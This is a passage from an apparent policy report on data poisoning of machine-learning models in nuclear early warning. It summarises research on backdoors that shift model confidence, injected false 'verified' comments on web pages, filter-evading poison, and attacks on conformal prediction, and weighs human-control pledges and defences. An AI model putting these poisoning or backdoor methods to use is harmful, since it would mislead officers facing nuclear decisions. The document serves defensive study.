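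| Record | Attacks | Estimated rate per day | 95 per cent interval | Chance of attack within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.005 | 0.00125 to 0.02 | 0.9 to 13 per cent |
| With six false attacks | 8 | 0.0194 | 0.0097 to 0.039 | 7 to 24 per cent |
| With 40 staged mobilisations | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 to 0.01 | 0.4 to 7 per cent |
| With one attack relabelled as peaceful | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 to 0.018 | 0.2 to 12 per cent |

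The six false attacks raise the estimate and make it look more precise. The upper limit of the interval is 16 times the lower limit for the original record, but only four times for the poisoned one. The poisoned interval also excludes 0.005, the estimate from the genuine record, so an analyst would conclude with some confidence that that estimate was too low. An exact calculation gives slightly different limits (0.0006 to 0.018 for the original record and 0.0084 to 0.038 for the poisoned one) but leads to the same conclusion.

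This could change what a government does. With the original record, analysts for the government that would send its submarines to sea at a weekly risk of 3 per cent would have to admit that the risk could be above or below that threshold. With the false attacks included, the whole range is above 3 per cent.

Staged mobilisations add no attacks, so the top of the interval is still 16 times the bottom, but the highest plausible weekly risk falls from 13 to 7 per cent. A cautious government that dispersed its missiles whenever the top of the range exceeded 10 per cent would disperse them if it used the genuine record, but not if it used the one with staged mobilisations. Relabelling a real attack is a poor way to create false certainty, because it barely changes the top of the range and makes the interval relatively wider.

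Duplicate records can also make the danger look greater than it is, even when every record is true. If four agencies each reported both attacks, and a clerk stored the reports as separate events, the archive would list eight attacks in 460 days of mobilisation. The interval would run from 0.0087 to 0.035, which again excludes 0.005.

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, studied deliberate poisoning by an attacker who can only delete or duplicate true records. One of their tests used data on 16,560 Mexican businesses from an experiment on small loans. The original analysis suggested that the loans slightly reduced profits, with an interval that just included zero. After 20 deletions and duplications, the estimated effect was a gain of 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43, which would probably have led a policymaker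 to expand the scheme. The changes also greatly altered the estimate of how much profits varied, which might have alerted a careful analyst.

Other changes were harder to notice. In a set of 404 records of house prices, Carreau and colleagues deleted or duplicated about 7 per cent and cut the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8. The estimated effect of the house's age barely changed. Removing duplicates would be only a partial defence, because it would also remove some genuine records and would not restore deleted ones. The attacker in these tests knew the data and the form of the statistical model. An outsider would rarely know these things about a classified archive, though a clerk who maintained it might.

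### Altered inputs

Most experiments on false confidence involve input deception, so they are weaker evidence about poisoning. But they do show that an attacker can change a model's confidence without changing its answers.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made tiny changes to photographs that altered a model's confidence without changing its answers. In one example, a model correctly identified a tank with high confidence and mistook binoculars for a tank with low confidence. After the changes, it was more confident about the binoculars. The method moves each right answer closer to the boundary between two categories, without crossing it, and moves each wrong answer further away. One model's accuracy stayed at 78 per cent, but almost all of the answers in its most confident fifth were wrong. The attacker in that test knew everything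 about the model, and the method also requires knowing which answers are wrong.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, raised one image model's calibration error from 5 to 61 points while its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent. Lowering confidence took fewer attempts than raising it. When the attacker could only query the model, one detector was 98 per cent accurate on images altered to cause wrong answers, but only 50.5 per cent accurate, about the level of guessing, on images altered to raise confidence. Its accuracy on images altered to raise confidence was 90 per cent when the attacker knew the model's inner workings.

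Developers can reduce the damage through adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data. Emde and colleagues attacked a model trained without it and raised its calibration error from 3.7 to 47.2 per cent without changing any of its predictions. When they attacked a model trained with it, the strongest attack they tried at the same level of alteration raised the error from 9.0 to 13.5 per cent. The protected model was therefore less well calibrated before the attack. Ledda and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes models less confident in general, and they also find that it narrows the range of confidence an attacker can reach.

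In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four models built to make fast, calibrated decisions. The models return a choice and a probability without written reasoning. The researchers gave them 1,440 simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers on a web page and clicking the right button, then added a comment to each page that presented a false answer as "verified". They call this poisoning, but it is input deception because they did not change the training data.

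One model's accuracy fell from 94.8 to 36.8 per cent when a comment gave a false answer, but its average confidence fell only from 93.0 to 83.4 per cent. A confidence threshold would have caught few of the errors. The comment made the model fail 838 tasks that it had previously got right, and in 631 of them its confidence in the wrong answer was at least 80 per cent. A newer version was 80.5 per cent accurate when given false answers, but only 27.2 per cent accurate when the comment gave a false meaning for the numbers instead.

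On a sample of 48 tasks, Li and colleagues compared a fast model with a version of the same underlying model that first wrote a very short chain of reasoning, and told both to treat outside claims cautiously. With reasoning, accuracy on tasks with the false comments rose from 38.5 to 95.8 per cent, and the average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. That average would only just meet the 2-second goal in the Defense Innovation Unit's request for missile-threat software, although the delay would hardly matter to a president. The instruction to be cautious was not enough by itself, and in three of the four fast models it made comments with false meanings more successful.

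### Altered training

Fewer experiments have changed a model's confidence by interfering with its training. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a trigger. When the trigger appeared, the backdoor spread the model's probabilities almost evenly over the possible answers but kept its original choice slightly ahead. With the simplest trigger, uncertainty rose on at least 97 per cent of test questions for every model.

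This is strong evidence that a backdoor can change a model's confidence without changing its answers, but it concerns false doubt, not false certainty. False doubt could still help a government planning a first strike, because the target's officers might wait for more evidence if a correct launch warning came with low confidence. The attack also requires control of the training itself, not just the data, because Zeng and colleagues changed the mathematical goal of the training.

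Obadinma and colleagues describe an earlier attack, from 2023, that comes closer to producing false certainty through data alone. It poisons the training data, without changing the labels, so that the model becomes highly confident about a chosen input that belongs to none of the categories it was trained on. A warning model should report low confidence when it classifies a missile unlike any in its training data. Such an attack might lead it to classify the missile with high confidence as something familiar and harmless.

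Poisoned examples can also weaken a defence that relies on a model's own uncertainty. In *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks*, Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues (2019) used a model that estimates its own lack of knowledge, and tried to spot images carrying a backdoor trigger by looking for unusually uncertain answers. When 10 per cent of a training set of handwritten digits was poisoned, a randomly chosen image with the trigger had a higher uncertainty score than a clean one about 83 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent poison, the figure was 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, because the model had learned to treat such images as normal.

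A second method measured how far each image was from a separate collection known to be clean. It ranked the two kinds of image correctly more than 99 per cent of the time at every level of poison on the digits, and 85 to 96 per cent of the time on a harder set of colour photographs. Few attackers could poison a tenth of an archive, and at lower levels a model's uncertainty may be a useful warning. But the second method needs images known to be clean, and a military archive might have none, especially of rare events.

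### Conformal prediction under poisoning

With conformal prediction, a model gives a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at least 90 per cent of the time, or whatever share the developer chooses. A larger set means more uncertainty.

The developer needs calibration data, which are labelled examples not used in training. Suppose these are 99 infrared recordings. For each one, the developer notes the score the model gives the correct label, then takes the tenth-lowest score as a threshold. If a new recording comes from the same source, the score of its correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere among the other 99, so it has a 10 per cent chance of falling below the threshold.

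Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the model scores a new recording at 0.55 for a launch, 0.30 for a wildfire and 0.15 for sunlight on cloud. The set contains launch and wildfire, so an officer can see that the recording might show a wildfire. An attacker who removed the hardest recordings from the calibration data could raise the threshold to, say, 0.4. The set would then contain only "launch", and the officer would no longer see wildfire as a possibility, even though the model's scores had not changed.

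The guarantee holds only on average over all cases, which is a serious weakness for warning systems even without an attacker. A system that processed a million harmless heat sources and 100 launches could leave "launch" out of the set for every real launch and still be right far more than 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration data, and peacetime recordings may not resemble wartime ones.

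Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, explain that poisoned training data alone cannot break the average guarantee as long as the calibration data resemble new cases. The developer sets the threshold after training, so a worse model gets a threshold that fits it. Poisoning can still enlarge the prediction sets or change particular ones, and an attacker who knew the calibration data could train the model to behave differently on them than on new cases.

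One defence against poisoning limits the influence of any single record. It divides the training data into parts, trains a model on each, and scores each possible answer by the number of models that vote for it. It also divides the calibration data, makes a prediction set from each part, and keeps the answers that appear in enough of the sets. One poisoned record can affect only one part, so an attacker has to corrupt several parts to change the result.

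Scholten and Günnemann tested the defence on small photographs in ten categories. With the calibration data split into 22 parts and up to four calibration examples poisoned, they could guarantee for 93 per cent of the sets that no attack would remove an answer. Poisoned training data was harder to protect against. With the training data split into 100 parts and four examples poisoned, the guarantee covered only 34 per cent of the sets, and the average set grew to about three of the ten categories. These guarantees assume the worst possible attack, so a real attack might do less damage.

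The defence also needs more data than a conflict archive is likely to hold. A 90 per cent guarantee requires at least nine examples in each calibration part, so 40 mobilisations would allow only four parts. A 99 per cent guarantee requires at least 99 examples in each part, so 40 mobilisations would not be enough for even one.

### Two alarms

Leaders are likely to judge a warning by whether a second source agrees with it. How much the second source adds depends on whether the two could have made the same mistake. Take the earlier figures for a single alarm: the odds of an attack on a given day are 1 to 100,000, and an alarm is about 1,000 times likelier when an attack is coming than when it is not. The odds after two independent alarms are:

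odds = (1/100,000) × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10

Odds of 10 to 1 mean a probability of about 91 per cent, up from about 1 per cent after one alarm. If the same error caused both alarms, the second adds no information and the probability stays at about 1 per cent.

Most real cases would fall between these extremes. Let s be the share of the first system's false alarms in which the same flaw also sets off the second. For the remaining false alarms, the second system also raises one 1 time in 1,000, as before. The table assumes that both systems detect a real attack.

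| Share of false alarms with a common cause (s) | Chance that an attack is coming, given two alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 91 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 48 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9 per cent |
| All | 1 per cent |

If only one false alarm in 100 has a common cause, the second alarm loses much of its value. Leaders who assumed that false alarms were independent would believe that an attack was 91 per cent likely when the evidence supported about 48 per cent. Developers would struggle to measure so small an overlap. A system that raised one false alarm every 1,000 days would need about 270 years to produce 100 of them, and only one of those would be expected to have a common cause.

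### Could shared training data defeat dual phenomenology?

If learned models shared training data, they could weaken the protection that dual phenomenology gives against false alarms. Developers might use one simulator to generate both the infrared and the radar examples, or take the labels for both from one archive of past events. They might also build a single model that combines infrared and radar readings.

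Experiments with altered inputs suggest that models of different designs can share weaknesses. Obadinma and colleagues altered images to reduce one model's confidence and then gave them to a model of a different type. The second model's calibration error rose from 5 points to between 10 and 20, depending on the method. The error was about 57 points when the simpler method was used on the model it was designed for. Galil and El-Yaniv used only models of other designs to develop an attack on a group of five models. The group's error rate on answers above the confidence threshold, averaged over every possible threshold, rose from 6 to 29 per cent. But neither experiment tested two types of sensor. In both, all the models received the same altered image, whereas a satellite and a radar receive different signals.

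The main objection to the idea of a shared failure is that the sensors stay physically separate whatever happens to the software. Sunlight on a cloud produces no radar echo, so a poisoned radar model would have no signal to misclassify. To cause a false alarm in both sensors, an attacker would have to produce a suitable signal in each at the same time and place. Officers could also compare the raw readings, as they did in 1979. Missile warning in the United States reportedly still relies on written rules, so there may be no shared training data there at present.

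The objection is weaker when both sensors can detect a real object. A rocket carrying a satellite gives off heat and reflects radar. If both models had been trained on data from the same faulty simulator, which linked long engine burns to attacks, both might misidentify the rocket. The ordinary calculation of the rocket's path would help expose the error by showing that it was not heading for an American target, but would be less useful while the engine was still burning.

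An attacker who wants to suppress a real warning does not need the two models to share data. If a rule requires both models to confirm a launch, a miss by either one prevents confirmation, so poisoning one model could be enough to delay the final assessment. Officers would still have the other sensor's alarm, but they might dismiss it as false because it was unconfirmed.

Physical separation also does not protect against a poisoned forecast, which can distort the estimated chance of attack even when both sensors and both their models work as designed. If false data raised the estimated odds of an attack before any sensor alarm from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, a single false alarm from the satellites would raise the estimated chance of attack to 9 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Two independent alarms would raise it to 99 per cent.

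## Human control and whether people catch machine errors

Most nuclear-armed states have promised that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Those promises rule out a launch that no human ordered, but they protect against an assessment corrupted by poisoned data only if the people who receive it notice that something is wrong.

### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

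Britain, France and the United States made the broadest commitment in a working paper for a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and intelligence. The US government repeated the promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as did the Trump administration in May 2026, when it promised to keep a human "in the loop". The Pentagon defined that phrase in 2012 for weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target, but there is no agreed definition for attack assessments.

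The other commitments are narrower or vaguer. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which leaves out everything that happens before the decision.

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the US defence authorisation law for 2025, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The section also welcomes AI as a way to make early-warning networks more secure, but urges care that it does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. That warning is the closest any of these texts comes to data poisoning, but it is part of a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025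 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authorisation.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It calls for human control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. General Assembly resolutions like this one are not binding, so it does not oblige those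 states to change their systems.

The most recent commitment came from talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview after returning from the meeting (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said that advanced AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that humans should always be involved in its military decisions (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

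| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Which actions are critical, and how people should check the information |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, forecasts and advice |
| US defence authorisation law for 2025 | Weapon functions, the checking of orders and the execution of the president's decisions | How AI may shape what the president is told |
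| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command systems that use AI | How oversight would work |
| United States and China, November 2026 | Military decisions that involve AI, especially major actions | What counts as human involvement |

Russia, India and Pakistan have made their own general statements on human control. Russia's report to the 2026 treaty conference gives human judgement a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, and India told a disarmament conference in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control.

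Suppose a poisoned model reports an attack, an officer passes the report on, the president orders a launch and crews carry it out. A person has made every decision, so the launch would satisfy both the 2024 US-China statement and the American law. It might also satisfy the British, French and American promise, provided that passing on a report counts as human involvement and "control" doesn't require the officer to be able to tell whether the report is right.

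In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the Arms Control Association calls human control necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have not agreed on definitions or means of accountability. A government could fairly defend vague wording by arguing that a short promise is easier to agree on and that publishing the details of its checks would help an attacker. But vague wording means that outsiders have to trust that the checks are adequate.

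### What Petrov knew

The best-known example of a person catching a machine's error is Stanislav Petrov's decision not to report a false alarm from the Soviet missile warning system in September 1983. Petrov doubted the alarm for two reasons that came from outside the satellite data. He expected an American first strike to involve more than five missiles, and he knew the warning system was new and largely untested.

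In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that if Petrov had reported the warning, Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation. The leaders might also have waited for radar, so nobody can know how close the alarm came to causing a war. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next officer in Petrov's position may simply trust the machine.

A poisoned system could remove both of Petrov's reasons for doubt. The 1983 error was an accident and happened to look unlike a real attack. Someone planting an error could choose a realistic one, such as 200 missiles heading for silos and command centres. A backdoored model might also have been in use for years without a noticeable mistake, so the officer would have no reason to consider it untested.

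One case is also weak evidence about how often people catch errors. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a single success is consistent with officers rejecting as few as 5 per cent of false alarms. Adding the NORAD alarm of 1979 and the two caused by a faulty chip in June 1980 makes four successes out of four, which raises that lower limit to only 47 per cent. Even that is probably too favourable, because believing one of these alarms might have led to a nuclear war that perhaps left nobody to record the failure.

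Petrov's judgement was also risky. If the missiles had been real, his decision not to report them would have used up some of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to respond. The case supports giving officers the knowledge and authority to question a warning, but not a general rule of disbelieving computers.

### Experiments with friendly and enemy aircraft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment on both, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

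Horowitz and Kahn asked participants to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants practised five times with feedback, then classified ten more aircraft from partly hidden pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and varied whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still being tested.

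People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their background in the technology, a score combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers in an estimated 20 per cent of rounds, those with somewhat more in 25 per cent, and those with the most in 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who know more understand its limits. These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes.

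Confidence in their own ability made people rely less on the AI. Participants who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. People can practise recognising aircraft in this way, but an officer assessing nuclear attacks can rehearse with simulations and has never had feedback from a real attack.

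Because members of the public may not behave like officers, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university.

| Result, in easier rounds where the AI contradicted the participant | Cadets | Public |
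|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
| Rejected right advice | 44.4 per cent | 45.1 per cent |

These percentages are shares of all such rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. The share of right advice that people rejected must have been well above 45 per cent.

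The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain it, but they cannot show that it does. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and they answered three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar. They were also future junior officers identifying aircraft, so the result may not apply to generals advising a president. Their training also didn't seem to make them better at accepting good advice. Some of their reluctance to accept it may have been ordinary confidence in their first answer, which the experiment could not separate from distrust of AI.

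The table's most important limit for data poisoning is that it covers only rounds in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because one of the three identifying features was completely hidden. A president reading a forecast of war has no picture to look at, and so is in a position more like that of participants in the harder rounds.

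### What players said about machine advice

The Institute for Security and Technology's tabletop exercise came closer to a nuclear decision. Wehsener and colleagues gave players more AI as the game went on, starting with separate tools, then a single stream of combined data, then decision support, and finally targeting. One round simulated attacks on the decision-support system.

The players expressed more confidence in human sources than in machine ones. Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the size of the difference and recommend studying it further. Some players argued that leaders have learned how much to doubt a human intelligence report but not how much to doubt an algorithm's output. Others replied that people probably overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence.

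Despite their mistrust, players were willing to leave the systems running during the crisis, partly to see how well they performed. Players largely accepted a tool for reducing casualties, but one for analysing the risk of escalation was far more controversial.

Wehsener and colleagues think the exercise would have gone very differently if the players had not included AI researchers, who knew which technical questions to ask. The policy specialists also distrusted the systems but could not tell whether the descriptions of them were realistic, so they might have distrusted a sound system as much as a poisoned one.

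People's stated views of machines may also differ from their behaviour. In the cadet experiment, participants changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst (6.1 per cent) as for an AI (6.5 per cent). The description of the adviser's testing had a much larger effect. Participants changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told the testing was extensive and 4.6 per cent when told it was incomplete.

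Describing a system as extensively tested made cadets almost twice as likely to follow its advice. Kahn and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign of good judgement, since a well-tested system normally deserves more trust. But a backdoored model could pass extensive tests and be accurately described as well tested, so the same judgement could mislead an officer.

### Why neither trust nor suspicion is enough

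Even without data poisoning, armed forces have made fatal mistakes both by relying on faulty automated systems and by rejecting correct output. In 2003, faults in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

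Poisoning makes it harder to balance trust and suspicion. Suppose a model produces 1,000 assessments, of which 990 are right and 10 are wrong because of poisoned data. An officer who accepts them all passes on 10 errors. An officer who rejects one in ten, without knowing which are wrong, will on average catch one error and discard 99 correct assessments. Rejecting more would catch more errors but discard more correct assessments in the same proportion. To do better, the officer needs evidence unaffected by the poisoning, such as the raw sensor readings that officers used in 1979.

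Without such evidence, people have to rely on other signs of error, such as an absurd output, low reported confidence or a record of frequent mistakes. A plausible error stated with high confidence by a usually accurate model gives none of these signs. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs instead of obvious failures. They also cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors when their software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

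A government planning a first strike would want its target's warning system to report that nothing is happening. That is the most plausible false output such a system can give, because it is true on almost every day, and an officer who sees no alarm has no particular reason to check. Researchers call failing to act because the software gave no alert an error of omission. The cadet experiment could not measure these errors because participants always gave their own answer first. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. If officers feel the same way, they may worry less about missing a real attack than about raising a false alarm.

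Poisoned data could also change what officers find plausible. Petrov compared the alarm with his general idea of how a nuclear war would start, but an officer who had spent the week reading a forecast based on poisoned data would be comparing one program's alarm with expectations that another program had helped to create.

Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the best remedy is to make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too hard to follow. In the tabletop exercise, technical players generally preferred to treat a model's output as an idea to investigate rather than as confirmation of what people already suspected. Investigating takes time, and it is disputed whether faster software would give leaders more of it. Some players also suggested reverting to the last trusted dataset after a suspected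 breach, but were unsure whether this was technically possible. If the data had been poisoned slowly, it might be unclear which dataset that was.

### Would automation make nuclear threats more effective?

The promises of human control assume that governments gain little by giving it up. Schwartz and Horowitz challenged that assumption in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), arguing that automated launch could help a government get its way in a crisis, so some leaders may be tempted to adopt it. They consider automated launch extremely dangerous and do not recommend it.

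A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Political scientists compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, which puts pressure on the other driver to do so. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat more believable in the same way, because a program will carry out its instructions regardless of the consequences, unless those instructions account for them.

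*Delegating Destruction*, by Schwartz and Horowitz, reports three survey experiments. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, the threat was not automated. In the other, AI would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

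| Sample | Effect of automation on the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat | Effect on willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Significant increase |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Significant increase | No significant effect |
| 117 British members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant effect | Support for crossing Russia's red line fell by about 9 points |

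In the first experiment, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the other version. The second experiment used milder wording that omitted a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, made the final decision. This may explain why the effect on backing down was not statistically significant in that experiment.

The results for members of parliament are harder to fit to the theory. They were less willing to defy Russia when the threat was automated, yet put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or thought that an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to cite as a reason for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation. It had just 117 participants and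 one scenario, so it provides only suggestive evidence that automation helps a threat succeed.

The effect was also limited. In the first experiment, between 42 and 47 per cent of participants still supported defying Russia, depending on the version. A leader who counted on automation to make NATO back down could easily have been wrong, and could not have stopped a launch if the system worked as described.

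Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on. A second objection is that a real government might be unable to confirm this, just as nobody could check where missiles were aimed after the 1994 agreement between Clinton and Yeltsin. Schwartz and Horowitz answer that even an unconfirmed claim could frighten an opponent who thought it might be true. They leave the size of that effect to future research.

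Automation would also remove the person who might catch a false alarm. Members of the public put the chance of an accidental Russian launch about 13 points higher when the threat was automated, though members of parliament saw no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear could help the threat succeed. But if Russia's warning system used a poisoned model that mistook an airliner for a NATO strike aircraft, the automated system would launch a nuclear weapon at a country that had not attacked, and Russia would face retaliation.

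## Protecting the data and limiting where learning is used

Officers may not have time in a crisis to check a poisoned model against independent evidence, but developers can protect the training data and test the finished model beforehand. Governments can also keep learned models out of the decisions where an error would do the most harm.

| Defence | What it protects against | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
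| Provenance records and signatures | Changes to data after someone recorded it | Data that was false or staged from the start |
| Outlier removal | Examples that look unlike the rest | Poison designed to look ordinary |
| Voting by separately trained models | A few false records, even if nobody finds them | Enough false records to reach most of the models |
| Searching a trained model | Strong backdoors | Weak backdoors, and poison that uses no trigger |
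| Tests on protected data | A general loss of accuracy | Backdoors whose trigger is missing from the test |

### Provenance and signed data

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, with other US agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends a provenance database that people can add to but not rewrite. Anyone who revises a record should add a digital signature to the new version, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Developers should also store a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone alters a single pixel, the hash no longer matches. Before each training run, developers should check the database's certificate and stop if the check fails.

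These measures would make some attacks much harder to hide. An insider who relabelled a record of a real attack as a peaceful mobilisation would leave the original label in place beside a signed change. Hashes also block a cheap attack on public image collections, many of which list web addresses instead of storing the pictures. An attacker can buy an expired address and replace the picture there. The NSA estimates that buying enough addresses to poison a collection often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60.

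The guidance gives no measured success rate for provenance records. A hash reveals practically any alteration, but a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. Satellite images of a staged exercise would be genuine, correctly signed and still misleading. The Pentagon's 2026 request for missile-threat software requires provenance, which would help investigators trace a bad source but wouldn't show whether the original data was misleading.

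Some of the guidance looks doubtful in light of later experiments. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents implanted a backdoor at every dataset size they tested. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean data even made the poison more effective. The guidance also treats gradual changes in a model's performance as probably natural and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack, but a country that staged one extra exercise every year to poison the data would also cause a gradual change.

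### Removing suspicious examples

Simple filters discard the examples that differ most from the rest. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each training image with a small set that experts have already confirmed as clean or poisoned. On a standard collection of small photographs, this method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images that had correct labels and no trigger. It discarded less than 2 per cent of the data, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time.

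The method works only if experts have already found a few of the attacker's images, which may be difficult. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 per cent of the poisoned images that had subtle alterations and correct labels. Many other filters need a set of images known to be clean. One of them performed worse than random selection when a single poisoned image got into its trusted set of 100.

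Filters may protect forecasts even less well. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues studied models that predict a number, as a launch-forecasting model does, in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026). They designed poisoned examples to look ordinary, and existing filters failed to stop them. Some filters left the model less accurate than no filter at all. A new filter based on the model's uncertainty did better, mainly when there were many poisoned examples.

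An attacker who knows how a filter works can adapt to it. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), such an attack reduced a filter's detection rate for poisoned examples from 90.4 to 73.8 per cent. A second check, which measured how fragile the trained models were when the researchers altered their input, still flagged every poisoned model. The margin was narrow, with a score of 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5, but the result is a good reason to use more than one defence.

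### Eleven models and a vote

Voting among models can limit the damage from data poisoning even if nobody finds the poisoned records. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced this defense against attacks that add or delete training examples. The developer divides the training data into parts that share no records, trains a separate model on each part, and takes the majority answer. A false record can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it.

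Suppose 11 models decide whether a recording shows a launch, and all 11 correctly answer yes. An attacker who corrupts five of them can change the vote only to 6 to 5, so the right answer still wins. Corrupting a sixth would reverse the result. In general, the winning answer is safe against k corrupted models if:

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

Each corrupted model moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. A unanimous vote of 11 models therefore protects against five corrupted models (k = 5). An 8 to 3 vote, with a lead of five, protects against only two.

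*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains that this guarantee assumes the worst case, in which one false record is enough to control a model. Six well-placed records might therefore overturn a unanimous vote. Three might be enough if the developer assigns records to models according to their contents, because altering a record could move it from one model's training data to another's, affecting both. Giving each record a permanent number that an attacker cannot change would prevent this.

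Voting reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks on language models from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent in Ghitu and Wicker's tests, but running many models slowed the answers. The defence for conformal prediction described earlier divides the data in the same way.

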